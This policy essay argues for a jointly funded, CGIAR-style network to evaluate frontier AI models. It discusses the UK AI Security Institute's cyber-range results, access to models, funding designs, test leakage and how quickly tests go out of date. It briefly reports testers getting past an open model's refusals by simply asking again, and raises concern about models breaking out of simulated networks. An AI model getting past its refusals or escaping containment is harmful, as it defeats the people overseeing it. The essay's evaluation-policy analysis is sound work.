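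A new network would find the institute's staff harder to match than its budget. Its senior staff have included former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. They know how developers work and are known to some of them, which presumably helps with access and recruitment.

The AI Security Institute says it has pre-deployment access to leading models and some knowledge of how companies build them. Its pages show that it has also signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Such memoranda usually record what both sides intend to do but give neither a legally enforceable right. Under these arrangements, the institute had nevertheless studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years by the time of its first trends report.

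### The test of GPT-6.2 Astra

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can attempt attacks without harming anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's ranges, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges, of which Zero Energy is the hardest so far. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models on that range.

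The builders of earlier ranges deliberately left a way in for the model to find, but they left none in Zero Energy, and security specialists reviewed its design. The range therefore measures whether a model can find its own route into a network that competent people have tried to protect, and follow it to the end without help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the time and cost of the successful runs.

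| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but the success is unlikely to be luck. A model that solved the range three times in four would succeed twelve times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time. The newer Astra also used well under half as much time and money as its predecessor.

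The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models can do, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from the public version. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the result should also be read with caution because no security team was watching the simulated network and an error in the setup gave the model a head start. Alert defenders at a real company might well have caught the attack.

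OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own rules. That rating applies to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The institute concluded that its results supported the rating. This confirmation is useful, but it provides little evidence of the institute's independence, because the institute and the developer agreed. It would be a harder test of that independence if a developer called its model safe and the institute's tests showed otherwise.

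All three models came from OpenAI, so the December results can't yet show whether its models are more dangerous than other developers' models. The institute expects to test other developers' models on such ranges in future.

### What a run costs and what a test costs

The $168 figure could easily mislead a finance ministry, because it covers only the estimated cost of using the model for one attempt. If every successful run had cost the median, the twelve by GPT-6.2 Astra and the eleven by GPT-6 Astra would have cost about $6,700 in total, which many governments could afford.

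Building the range was a much larger job. Constantin reports that the institute took five months to design, build and secure it, working with SpecterOps, a private security firm. The British government's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, reviewed the design. If ten people worked on it full time, each costing £120,000 a year with overheads, the range would have cost £500,000 (about $670,000) to build, a hundred times the cost of the successful runs. With only three people, it would still have cost thirty times as much as the runs.

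Some of that expense went on security, which testers need because a model that is good at breaking into networks might break out of the simulated one. Hürriyet Daily News noted that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during tests in the months before the British budget.

Both Astra models solved the Zero Energy range the first time the institute tried them on it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he had expected it to last a lot longer. The institute can still use the range to measure how quickly weaker models catch up and to separate some strong models by time and cost, but it will probably need another range to find the limits of the next leading model. A range would be better value if the institute could use it for years, since $670,000 spread over twenty models is $33,500 a model.

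Not every test is this expensive. Most Kiswahili fraud tasks, for example, could run without a simulated company network. But a research network that budgeted for model use but not for the people who write and replace the tests would run out of useful tests within a year or two.

### Why access is scarce

To test GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the institute needed OpenAI to give it access to the model before public release and with the safeguards off. Governments can't buy this kind of access as a standard product. Adan and colleagues point out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and a developer that agrees now can refuse later.

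Developers gain something from allowing outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier laboratories, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside testers can help confirm a company's safety claims, bring a separate method and supply expertise that the company lacks. But the report says members use such testing "where appropriate", which they judge themselves, to complement the assessments of their internal teams.

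Britain can offer developers a good deal in return for access. Its testers have found weaknesses that companies could fix before release, and its cyber specialists know things about attacks that private firms may not. A group of governments with no such record would have less to bargain with at first. Its best offer would probably be tests that developers can't easily produce themselves, such as fraud tasks written by people who know how M-Pesa scams work.

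Developers also have a legitimate reason to limit access. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-secured network for less than the price of a cheap phone, at least when nobody is actively defending it. The more dangerous a model is, the more the public needs somebody to test it and the fewer people a responsible company will trust with the unrestricted version. Chatham House, a London think tank, assessed proposals for a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on Europe's particle physics centre. It noted that some researchers worried that sharing advanced models with a central institution could compromise the models' security, especially if testers had to copy them.

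The same assessment suggested that a joint body might be uniquely placed to broker access for many researchers at once. This is plausible because a company would rather negotiate one agreement and inspect one secure site than deal with thirty governments. The body would still depend on what the companies chose to tell it. Chatham House doubted that the laboratories' voluntary promises of access would mean much without regulation.

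### What AEF-1 asks for

Outside evaluators have tried to write down the least they need. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published a standard called AEF-1. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, a credible independent evaluation has to meet these conditions:

- **Access.** Evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the model. Ideally they can also examine its internals.
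- **Resources.** They have enough computing to explore and repeat their tests, and enough time to do so thoroughly.
- **Analytic autonomy.** They decide what to test, which methods to use and how to present the results.
- **Transparency.** They are open about their methods.

Britain's test did fairly well by this standard. The institute had more than the minimum access, published a technical report and disclosed its own setup error. Time is the most doubtful point. Constantin reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. At the median length, twelve consecutive runs would have taken nearly eight days, so the institute must have run several at once. A team with fewer machines or a slower connection to the model could not have finished. Four days also leave little time to notice a setup mistake, correct it and start again.

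An ordinary paid account may not meet the minimum for access, even though it lets a ministry type whatever it likes. A test that sends 200 requests for phishing messages looks exactly like the work of a criminal, and the developer may close the account halfway through. Researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and some have called for a "safe harbour", a promise that developers will not punish good-faith testing. For a small institute, that promise might be worth more than free credits.

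The autonomy condition is harder to check from outside. An evaluator who needs access to the same company's next model has a reason to soften a harsh finding, even if nobody at the company asks for it. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work that describes this kind of implicit pressure on researchers who depend on industry for computing. A softened report would look much like any other, so readers can't tell from published reports whether the UK institute has ever been under this pressure. CGIAR's centres had a similar problem with donors, but a centre that displeased one donor could look for another, whereas only OpenAI can provide access to an unreleased OpenAI model.

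AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time, so an institute could meet every condition for one test and have no right to run another. It largely takes for granted the terms that would matter most to a network that wants to compare successive models: how long access lasts, how much notice a developer gives before ending it, and what happens to a test in progress.

### When a government withdraws the model

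Even a willing developer may not be free to give access. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by the legal and security site Lawfare, describes how the United States intervened that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

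The withdrawal lasted 19 days. A foreign team testing either model at the time would probably have had to stop, and a signed agreement with Anthropic would have been little help, because a company can't promise to break its own country's law. An interruption of that length is a nuisance for a university study but more serious for a government deciding whether its hospitals or banks should use the model, and nobody outside Washington could have known in June that the ban would be short.

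An executive order that month also called for a framework under which the American government could see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls it a licensing system in practice. That seems fair, since the government had just shown that it could take a model off the market. In November the technology news site The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Other governments therefore can't easily tell whether their own testers could take part.

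The same power could help a shared network. If the US government wanted people abroad to trust American models, it could press its companies to admit foreign evaluators. But the network's access would then depend on its relations with the United States, which could object to some of its members or lose interest after an election. The US government has already withdrawn once from CGIAR's governance, and the centres lost money as a result. A similar withdrawal here could also cut the network off from the models it was set up to test.

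Recipients of seed had much more security than testers who use a model through a developer's online service, because those testers never have a copy to keep. Once Indian farmers had harvested their first crop of the wheat from Mexico, nobody in Mexico or Washington could have taken it back.

### What open-weight models allow

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets people keep a copy. An institute can test that copy with full white-box access for as long as it likes. The developer can't change or withdraw it, so a test from this year will still be repeatable in five years.

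Private hosting also helps keep tests secret. When a tester queries a closed model through the developer's service, the tasks pass through the developer's computers. Testers can run an open-weight model without sending any data back to the developer, so the network would have one less way to leak its tasks.

The tests are also reasonably priced. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute compared two open models with closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models with open weights. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and an institute that rented its own chips might pay more.

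The drawback is that open models lag behind closed ones. The institute measured the gap by matching each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute estimates that the overall gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

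That estimate fits the best open model better than it fits open models in general. On the long attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not among the leaders. The institute treats its results on long attacks as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them. It tested only cyber skills, so the gap in persuasion or in Kiswahili could be larger or smaller.

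A lag of four to seven months can also mean a large difference in ability. The simulated attack had 32 steps, and GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until about step 11, then stalled. Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out. A country that tested only open models that summer would have seen no sign that an AI model could complete the attack. If the gap stayed the same, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between March and June 2027. However, the institute warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps of 2026.

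Britain's published results can therefore be an early warning for other countries. If a closed model can do something dangerous now, a bank in Nairobi may have a few months before criminals can download a model that does the same. The bank can use that time without access to the closed model, but only if someone has run a test relevant to its own risks, and tests on a British cyber range won't reveal much about mobile-money fraud.

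For some harms, an open model is the right thing to test anyway. A fraudster who downloads one faces no account checks or monitoring, and he can remove any refusals the developer trained into it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the British testers got past the refusal by simply asking again. If a Kenyan ministry wants to know what a local gang could do cheaply and without being noticed, it would learn much of the answer by testing the best open models, and no company could stop it from doing so.

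The ministry can't learn from open models whether the closed products that most Kenyans use are safe. Many of the protections on those products, such as filters and account bans, are separate from the model's weights and run on the developer's computers. The ministry can test some of these protections after release through an ordinary account, though it risks losing the account. It needs the developer's agreement to test the next model before Kenyans start using it.

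The supply of new open models is not guaranteed either. Those that the British institute judged strongest came from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing weights for commercial reasons or on Beijing's orders. Evaluators could keep studying the existing models, but would learn less from them each month about the newest ones. A network could still start its work on open models without needing permission, and use the results to show developers that it can be trusted with more access.

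## Designs for a jointly funded evaluation network and how they could fail

Researchers, governments and UN officials have proposed several international bodies that would share AI research, testing or computing. None seems to have taken CGIAR as a model, since searches of the web and of AI research papers turned up no plan that does so by name. The proposals differ mainly in who would pay, who could join and whether anyone would get to test AI companies' models.

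### Proposals from Stanford to Bridgetown

In 2021 an American government commission recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, published in May 2022 by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University, set out who would fund and run it. The US National Science Foundation would be the main American funder, and an American university would host the institute. Allied governments would sign a founding agreement and contribute according to their means, and could give part of their share in hardware, data or staff. Members would set broad priorities together, but an independent academic committee would choose the projects, much as a panel of scientists once advised CGIAR's donors.

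The funding would be less well protected. Members' contributions would go into an operating fund, which would pay for administration and help start a few projects. After that, each project would need sponsors, such as governments, universities, companies or foundations. The committee could reject a bad project, but it would struggle to keep a good one going without a sponsor. CGIAR's centres have had the same trouble with earmarked grants.

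Zhang and colleagues also suggest an endowment, though one of their examples is discouraging. The U.S.-Israel Binational Science Foundation relies largely on an endowment that nobody had added to since 1984, and it says its greatest challenge is the rising cost of research. At 3 per cent inflation, a sum that stayed the same from 1984 to 2022 would have lost about two-thirds of its buying power.

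For a country without a frontier laboratory, the bigger obstacle is membership. The institute was meant for "like-minded" governments, and the blueprint mentions nine possible early partners, all of them wealthy and six of them now members of the Network. The blueprint also has no plan for getting access to companies' models, which is understandable for a document written six months before ChatGPT came out. It relied on US leadership, which looks less dependable now that the US has withdrawn from CGIAR's governance once and taken no part in the Network's latest joint exercise.

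Other plans are based on CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines a Safety Project that would give researchers exceptional computing resources, engineers and access to models. The project would publish its safety findings, but member states could own or cheaply license its commercially valuable inventions. This would give governments a reason to join early instead of waiting for others to pay.

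CERN shares machines that no member could sensibly build alone. Its largest collider cost about $4.75 billion, according to the Stanford blueprint. Some AI evaluation also needs one expensive, secure site, especially white-box work on dangerous models. But a Kiswahili fraud test mostly needs people who know the local scams, and they would likely lose touch with those scams if they moved to Geneva.

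*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a CERN-like body might help spread technology with harmful uses, and that companies might do less safety research of their own. It recommends strict rules on membership and security, and joint appointments for researchers from leading laboratories. These appointments would bring in expertise, but an evaluator who also works for a developer can hardly be independent of it.

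Before India's AI summit in February 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, listed a "CERN for AI" first among three expected outcomes. At the summit, 86 countries signed a declaration that highlighted voluntary, non-binding initiatives, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Such initiatives fall far short of an agreement by governments to fund a laboratory.

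The African AI Safety Institute that Segun and colleagues proposed in 2025 would be closer to the people who need the tests. Their plan also includes an early-warning system and a yearly forum at African Union level. They mention earlier calls for a regional task force under the African AI Council, and a task force might be quicker to set up than an institute. Kenya is the only African country in the Network, so a continental institute would fill a gap. It would still need a host country, steady funding and access to closed models.

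The Network could also take on more of this work. It has experience of joint testing but no common budget. A permanent secretariat with a modest fund could maintain the software, schedule tests and pay for runs by members with little money. This is probably the cheapest option because it requires no new organisation, but the secretariat would answer to the existing members, almost all of which are rich.

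Shared testing gained political support on 9 November 2026, when governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a standard format for non-sensitive findings and a public repository that could hold testing tools and results. It also says the Network can help make methods and results accessible to countries in different regions. But it commits no money to any of this, and developers promise to support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

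The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies as signers and remained open to others. A day later, the Dutch list had nine states and nine companies, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added and Sakana AI no longer listed. Sierra Leone was the only African signer, and Kenya was on neither list. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

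Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted it to include independent oversight, and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) listed an agreed testing regime among his suggested starting points. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

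Guterres wants to build on two UN bodies, a dialogue that gives every country a voice and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. The UN launched both in September 2025, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). Someone still has to run the tests that produce this evidence. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so his successor will have to secure agreement on any framework.

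To address the cost, participants at the Bridgetown summit also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies create shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models. The summit's final call urged more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Both are still appeals for money. Even with the chips, evaluators would need access to closed models and money to pay the people who grade the models' replies.

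| Proposal | Who would pay | Host | Members | Main work | Access to closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's institute | US first, then members by means | An American university | Like-minded governments | AI research | No plan |
| CERN-like safety body | Members jointly | Not settled | Broad in the long run | Safety research | A main attraction |
| African AI Safety Institute | Not settled | Not settled | African states | Tests in 25 or more languages, early warning | Not settled |
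| Network with a secretariat | Members, through a new fund | Britain coordinates now | Ten now | Joint tests and guidance | Members' own arrangements |
| Regional chip pools | Governments, businesses, philanthropies | Not settled | Mainly the Global South | Basic computing | Outside the proposal |

Microsoft's *Global Governance* concludes from a set of case studies that the functions AI governance needs matter more than which institution it should copy. This is sensible advice for an evaluation network because its functions belong in different places. Dangerous models need a secure central site, neighbouring countries can share computing, and people exposed to a scam are the best judges of it. CGIAR is a useful model mainly because it already divides its work between shared centres and national programmes.

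### A design borrowed from CGIAR

A CGIAR-like network for AI evaluation could have a central test platform, a few regional centres, national teams and a pooled fund. The platform would maintain the software, keep records of past results, check the statistics and negotiate with developers. It could be small, with perhaps 30 staff, and it would have no say in which harms a country tests for.

The regional centres would run most of the evaluations. One might serve East Africa from Nairobi. Each would have its own engineers who could carry out a whole evaluation, its own chips for open models, and its own accounts with developers. Like CGIAR's centres, they would be separate legal bodies, so they could carry on if the platform lost its funding.

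National teams would choose which harms to test for, write the tasks and decide what the results mean for their country. A team might have five permanent staff and a list of native speakers it pays by the hour. These teams are the AI equivalent of national crop breeders, and the network would be of little use without them.

The fund would pay for the platform, the centres and a basic national team in any member country that couldn't afford one. Members would rank the harms they wanted to test for, and the fund would divide the money based on this ranking. Contributions would depend on national income, as in the Stanford blueprint.

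The network should have working centres before it has a charter. CGIAR's donors could judge working centres before they agreed to anything. Harris likewise argues in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* that philanthropies should act first. A foundation could pay for one or two regional centres for three years, and governments could then decide whether the centres' tests were worth a permanent contribution.

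### A Kiswahili fraud test from start to finish

Imagine that Kenyan phone companies report a rise in messages asking people to return a payment "sent by mistake". Kenya's team collects recent examples from the companies and the police, with names removed, and puts this fraud at the top of its list. Tanzania has the same problem with different payment services, so its team works with Kenya's.

They write 200 tasks, half set in each country. In 160 of them, someone asks the model to help with the fraud. The other 40 are honest requests, such as one from a shopkeeper who really did send money to the wrong number and wants to ask for it back politely. If each task takes four hours to write, check with a second native speaker and revise, the set takes 800 hours, or five weeks for four people.

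The Nairobi centre first tries the tasks on an open-weight model that it runs on its own chips, so no developer sees the tasks. Some turn out to be faulty. One might give the wrong daily limit for a payment service, which would make even a well-written scam message look unconvincing.

The centre then runs each corrected task five times on each of three closed models, producing 3,000 replies. The platform has already agreed with the developers that this account may send harmful-looking requests.

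An AI judge marks all the replies, and native speakers mark a random fifth of them without knowing which model wrote each one. The speakers' marks can correct the judge's total. Say the judge finds that 20 per cent of one model's replies to the fraud requests would help a fraudster. In the sample, the speakers agree with 80 per cent of those findings, but they find that 10 per cent of the replies the judge passed as harmless would also have helped. The corrected rate is 0.20 × 0.80 plus 0.80 × 0.10, or 24 per cent.

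A second regional centre repeats some of the runs from scratch to catch setup errors. The developers see the report 30 days before publication and can point out factual mistakes, but they can't stop its release.

The Kenyan and Tanzanian teams then have to interpret the 24 per cent result. If ordinary fraudsters already have templates that work just as well, the model may mainly save them time. If the model's messages work much better than those now in circulation, phone companies could delay large refunds or warn customers about the new wording. The teams publish the method, the scores and a few sample tasks, and the Nairobi centre keeps the remaining tasks sealed.

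When a developer releases its next model, the centre can repeat the test within days. Ghana's team can borrow the tasks under the same secrecy rules, replace the payment services and rewrite the scams that wouldn't fool a Ghanaian. Without the network, each country would have had to build the whole test on its own and negotiate separately with each developer.

### Illustration: a $40 million budget after a 36 per cent cut

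In this hypothetical case, the network starts with $40 million a year, less than half of what Britain's institute receives, and ring-fences $8 million for software, records and replacing old tasks. Its income then falls by 36 per cent, the actual fall in CGIAR's baseline budget between 2025 and 2026.

| Item ($m) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-fenced software, records and task replacement | 8.0 | 8.0 |
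| Regional centres | 12.0 | 6.6 |
| National teams | 12.0 | 6.6 |
| Computing and model use | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| New kinds of test | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Total | 40.0 | 25.6 |

The network loses $14.4 million, all of it from the unprotected $32 million, which falls by 45 per cent to $17.6 million. If there were four regional centres, each would have $1.65 million instead of $3 million, which might be too little to keep enough engineers. Closing two centres would save the other two but leave half the regions without an evaluator.

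Ring-fencing more money would make this worse. If $16 million were protected, the other $24 million would fall by 60 per cent to $9.6 million, leaving the network with excellent software but hardly anyone to use it.

Payment in advance helps more because it reduces the loss itself. If donors had already paid half of the year's budget and the 36 per cent cut applied only to the other half, the network would lose $7.2 million and unprotected work would shrink by 22.5 per cent. A reserve of $7.2 million would have the same effect, but it could be used only once.

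### Eight ways the network could fail

Each of the main dangers would probably show some early sign, and each has at least a partial remedy, though every remedy has drawbacks.

| Failure | Early sign | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor withdrawal | Pledges arrive later or cover fewer years | Payment in advance, and a limit on any one donor's share | A smaller budget at first |
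| Agenda capture | A top-ranked harm gets no money for a second year | A published ranking, and a minimum untied share in every contribution | Some donors give less |
| Loss of model access | A developer shortens its notice periods or narrows its accounts | Written terms with several developers, and chips for open models | Lawyers, hardware and some out-of-date results |
| Local teams reduced to annotation | National and regional staff mark replies but start no runs | Each region leads at least one full test a year | Slower work and less consistent scores |
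| Leaked tests | Models do better on used tasks than on sealed ones | Few copies, and a reserve of unused tasks | More writing, and results that are harder to check |
| Dangerous findings shared too widely | More people can open a sensitive file than work on it | Conclusions for all members, details for vetted staff | Resentment among members who see less |
| Rivalry between states | A member tries to delay a test of its own companies' models | No vetoes, and the same test for every country's models | A major power may stay out |
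| Duplication of national work | Two institutes announce the same test | A register of planned tests | Staff time and less freedom for members |

Good results are only partial protection, because a donor may leave for reasons unrelated to the network, such as an election or a cut in aid. The damage depends on the donor's share. If a country that paid 40 per cent of the $40 million budget left, unprotected work would fall by half. Capping each donor's share at 25 per cent would limit the fall to just under a third. The cap could mean turning down money from the most enthusiastic government, which would be hard for a young organisation. Long commitments would also help, and *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* calls for long-term investment from CGIAR's donors in place of short projects.

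Agenda capture could happen without any donor giving an order. If the available grants were mostly for cybersecurity, the network would hire cybersecurity experts, who would propose more tests in their own field. After five years, perhaps nobody on the staff would know much about mobile-money fraud. A published ranking would make the drift visible, but donors may sometimes be right about a danger that members haven't noticed yet. Members should therefore revise the ranking every year and let donors argue for changes in public.

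Losing access to models is the failure the network could do least to prevent. A developer might refuse to renew an agreement after a harsh report, or its government might forbid access. If the network had agreements with several developers that ended in different years, it would be unlikely to lose all access at once. It could also publish the terms each developer offers, since a company that had just signed the Paris Call might be embarrassed to offer worse terms than its competitors. If all the closed models became unavailable, the network could still evaluate open ones.

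Local teams could become annotators without anyone planning it. Whenever an important model came out, the platform's engineers would be able to test it fastest, so letting them do it would seem reasonable each time. After a few years, the Nairobi staff would have marked thousands of replies without learning to run a test. The network could publish each year how many test runs start outside the platform. It should also accept that a test led from Nairobi may at first take longer than one run by the platform.

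In its early decades, CGIAR had no reason to worry about leaks because its centres gave new varieties away and thought privatising them was contrary to their mission, according to Jefferson's *When Public Goods Go Private*. Secret AI tasks, by contrast, must be protected from leaks, and the risk grows with the number of copies. If 30 national teams each held a copy and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45 per cent. With three copies it would be about 6 per cent. The public repository in the Paris Call would suit software, methods and retired tasks, but not tasks still in use.

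Developers also see every task sent to their closed models. Contracts could forbid them to keep the tasks or train on them, but the network would have trouble verifying compliance. Holding some tasks in a sealed reserve would allow a partial check. If a model passed 80 of 100 used tasks but only 50 of 100 equally difficult unused ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The same percentage gap with only 20 tasks of each kind would be much weaker evidence.

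A leaked method for getting past a model's safeguards could harm the public, whereas leaking a fraud test mainly makes the test less useful. Most members need to know that the weakness exists, whom it affects and whether the developer has fixed it, but only a few people need the exact requests that worked. Zhang and colleagues point out that a centre without classified work can recruit more widely from member countries. This is a good reason for the network to begin with fraud and similar harms, and leave attacks on computer networks or biological weapons to institutes that already have secure sites. If the network took on such work later, each member should be able to have someone vetted, so that the details don't stay with the rich countries.

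Rivalry between the United States and China would make all of this harder. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the two countries moving apart in 2026. American companies make many of the leading closed models, and Chinese companies make the strongest open ones, so a network that tested only one side's models would look partisan and miss much of the danger. The network could instead run the same tasks on both countries' models and publish the results on the same day. Fraud is again a sensible place to start because no government openly defends it.

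It may be easier to agree on shared methods than to agree to share secrets. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report, whose contributors include Chinese companies and European safety researchers, calls for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence, and for more countries to have usable testing tools. That is encouraging, although companies and governments give up very little by agreeing with a general statement. Their response to a test that embarrassed a national champion would be a better measure of their commitment.

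Duplication could undermine the case for pooling, even though it sounds like the least serious of the eight problems. Ministers like to announce national achievements, so three institutes might each build a test of hacking skill while none built a test in Hausa. A register of planned tests would help if entries lapsed after six months without progress. Otherwise, a member could reserve a topic and do nothing. Some repetition should stay, since the Network's pilot found Singapore's scoring error only because three institutes had run the same test.

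The safeguards can also conflict. Keeping fewer copies of the tasks protects them, but if the platform keeps the only copies, the teams that wrote the tasks lose control of them. The regional centres could instead hold the sealed copies for their own regions. Kenya's tasks would then stay in Nairobi, with one backup elsewhere, and the platform would need permission to use them.

### How quickly tests wear out

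ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, shows how quickly a test can become outdated. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading AI models scored under 1 per cent, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

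That score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The setup is the software around a model, which presents the task, passes on the model's answers and may help it keep track of its work. The same model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on that setup. The standard setup could therefore still separate two leading models in November, while the adapted one left no room to measure improvement.

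A network would want both scores. The standard setup compares models more fairly because they all get the same help. The adapted setup is more informative for dangerous skills, since a determined criminal will also adjust his software to get the most from a model. If a network had published only the standard score, GPT-6.2 Astra would have looked far from solving all of ARC-AGI-3 when it could already do so.

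The previous version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, lasted longer. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8 per cent 18 months later. Scores on the newer version rose from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent in eight months. Two tests are too few to establish a trend, but a network could not safely assume that its next test would last two years.

Crop varieties usually stay useful for much longer. The potato variety Victoria has benefited Uganda for 25 years, and many Ugandan maize growers still plant an older drought-tolerant variety. Victoria is unusually successful, but even a variety that stayed useful for ten years would last 15 times as long as an eight-month test. A $600,000 test that stays useful for eight months costs $75,000 per useful month, while a variety that cost the same and lasted 25 years would cost $2,000 per month.

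New strains of rust can overcome a wheat variety's resistance, and breeders then have to replace the variety. Unlike rust, which can't anticipate breeders' plans, AI developers may work directly on the skills that a well-known test measures.

AI tests become less useful in different ways. A test of hacking skill becomes less informative as scores approach 100 per cent, but by then evaluators have answered the main question and can turn to whether the safeguards hold. A fraud test can go out of date even if the models stay the same, because criminals move on to other scams.

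Replacing all the tasks at once would make new results hard to compare with past ones. If a model succeeds at 40 per cent of the old fraud tasks and 25 per cent of the new ones, the new set is harder. A later model that scores 35 per cent on the new set is more dangerous than the first, even though its score is below 40 per cent. Evaluators can see this only if they run both sets on at least one model, and preferably several. Replacing a quarter of the tasks at a time would make the comparison easier.

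The lifespan of a task also limits how many languages the network can cover. In the illustrative budget, $1 million of the ring-fenced money might go to simple tasks like those in the Kiswahili test. At $400 each, including wages, checking and trial runs, that would pay for 2,500 tasks a year. If tasks lasted two years, the network would have a stock of 5,000, or 200 for each of 25 languages. If they lasted eight months, it would have about 1,670, or 67 per language. A score of 30 per cent on 67 tasks could plausibly mean a true rate anywhere from 19 to 41 per cent. The network would then have to cover fewer languages, spend more on writing tasks, or accept that it would often miss a model getting worse.
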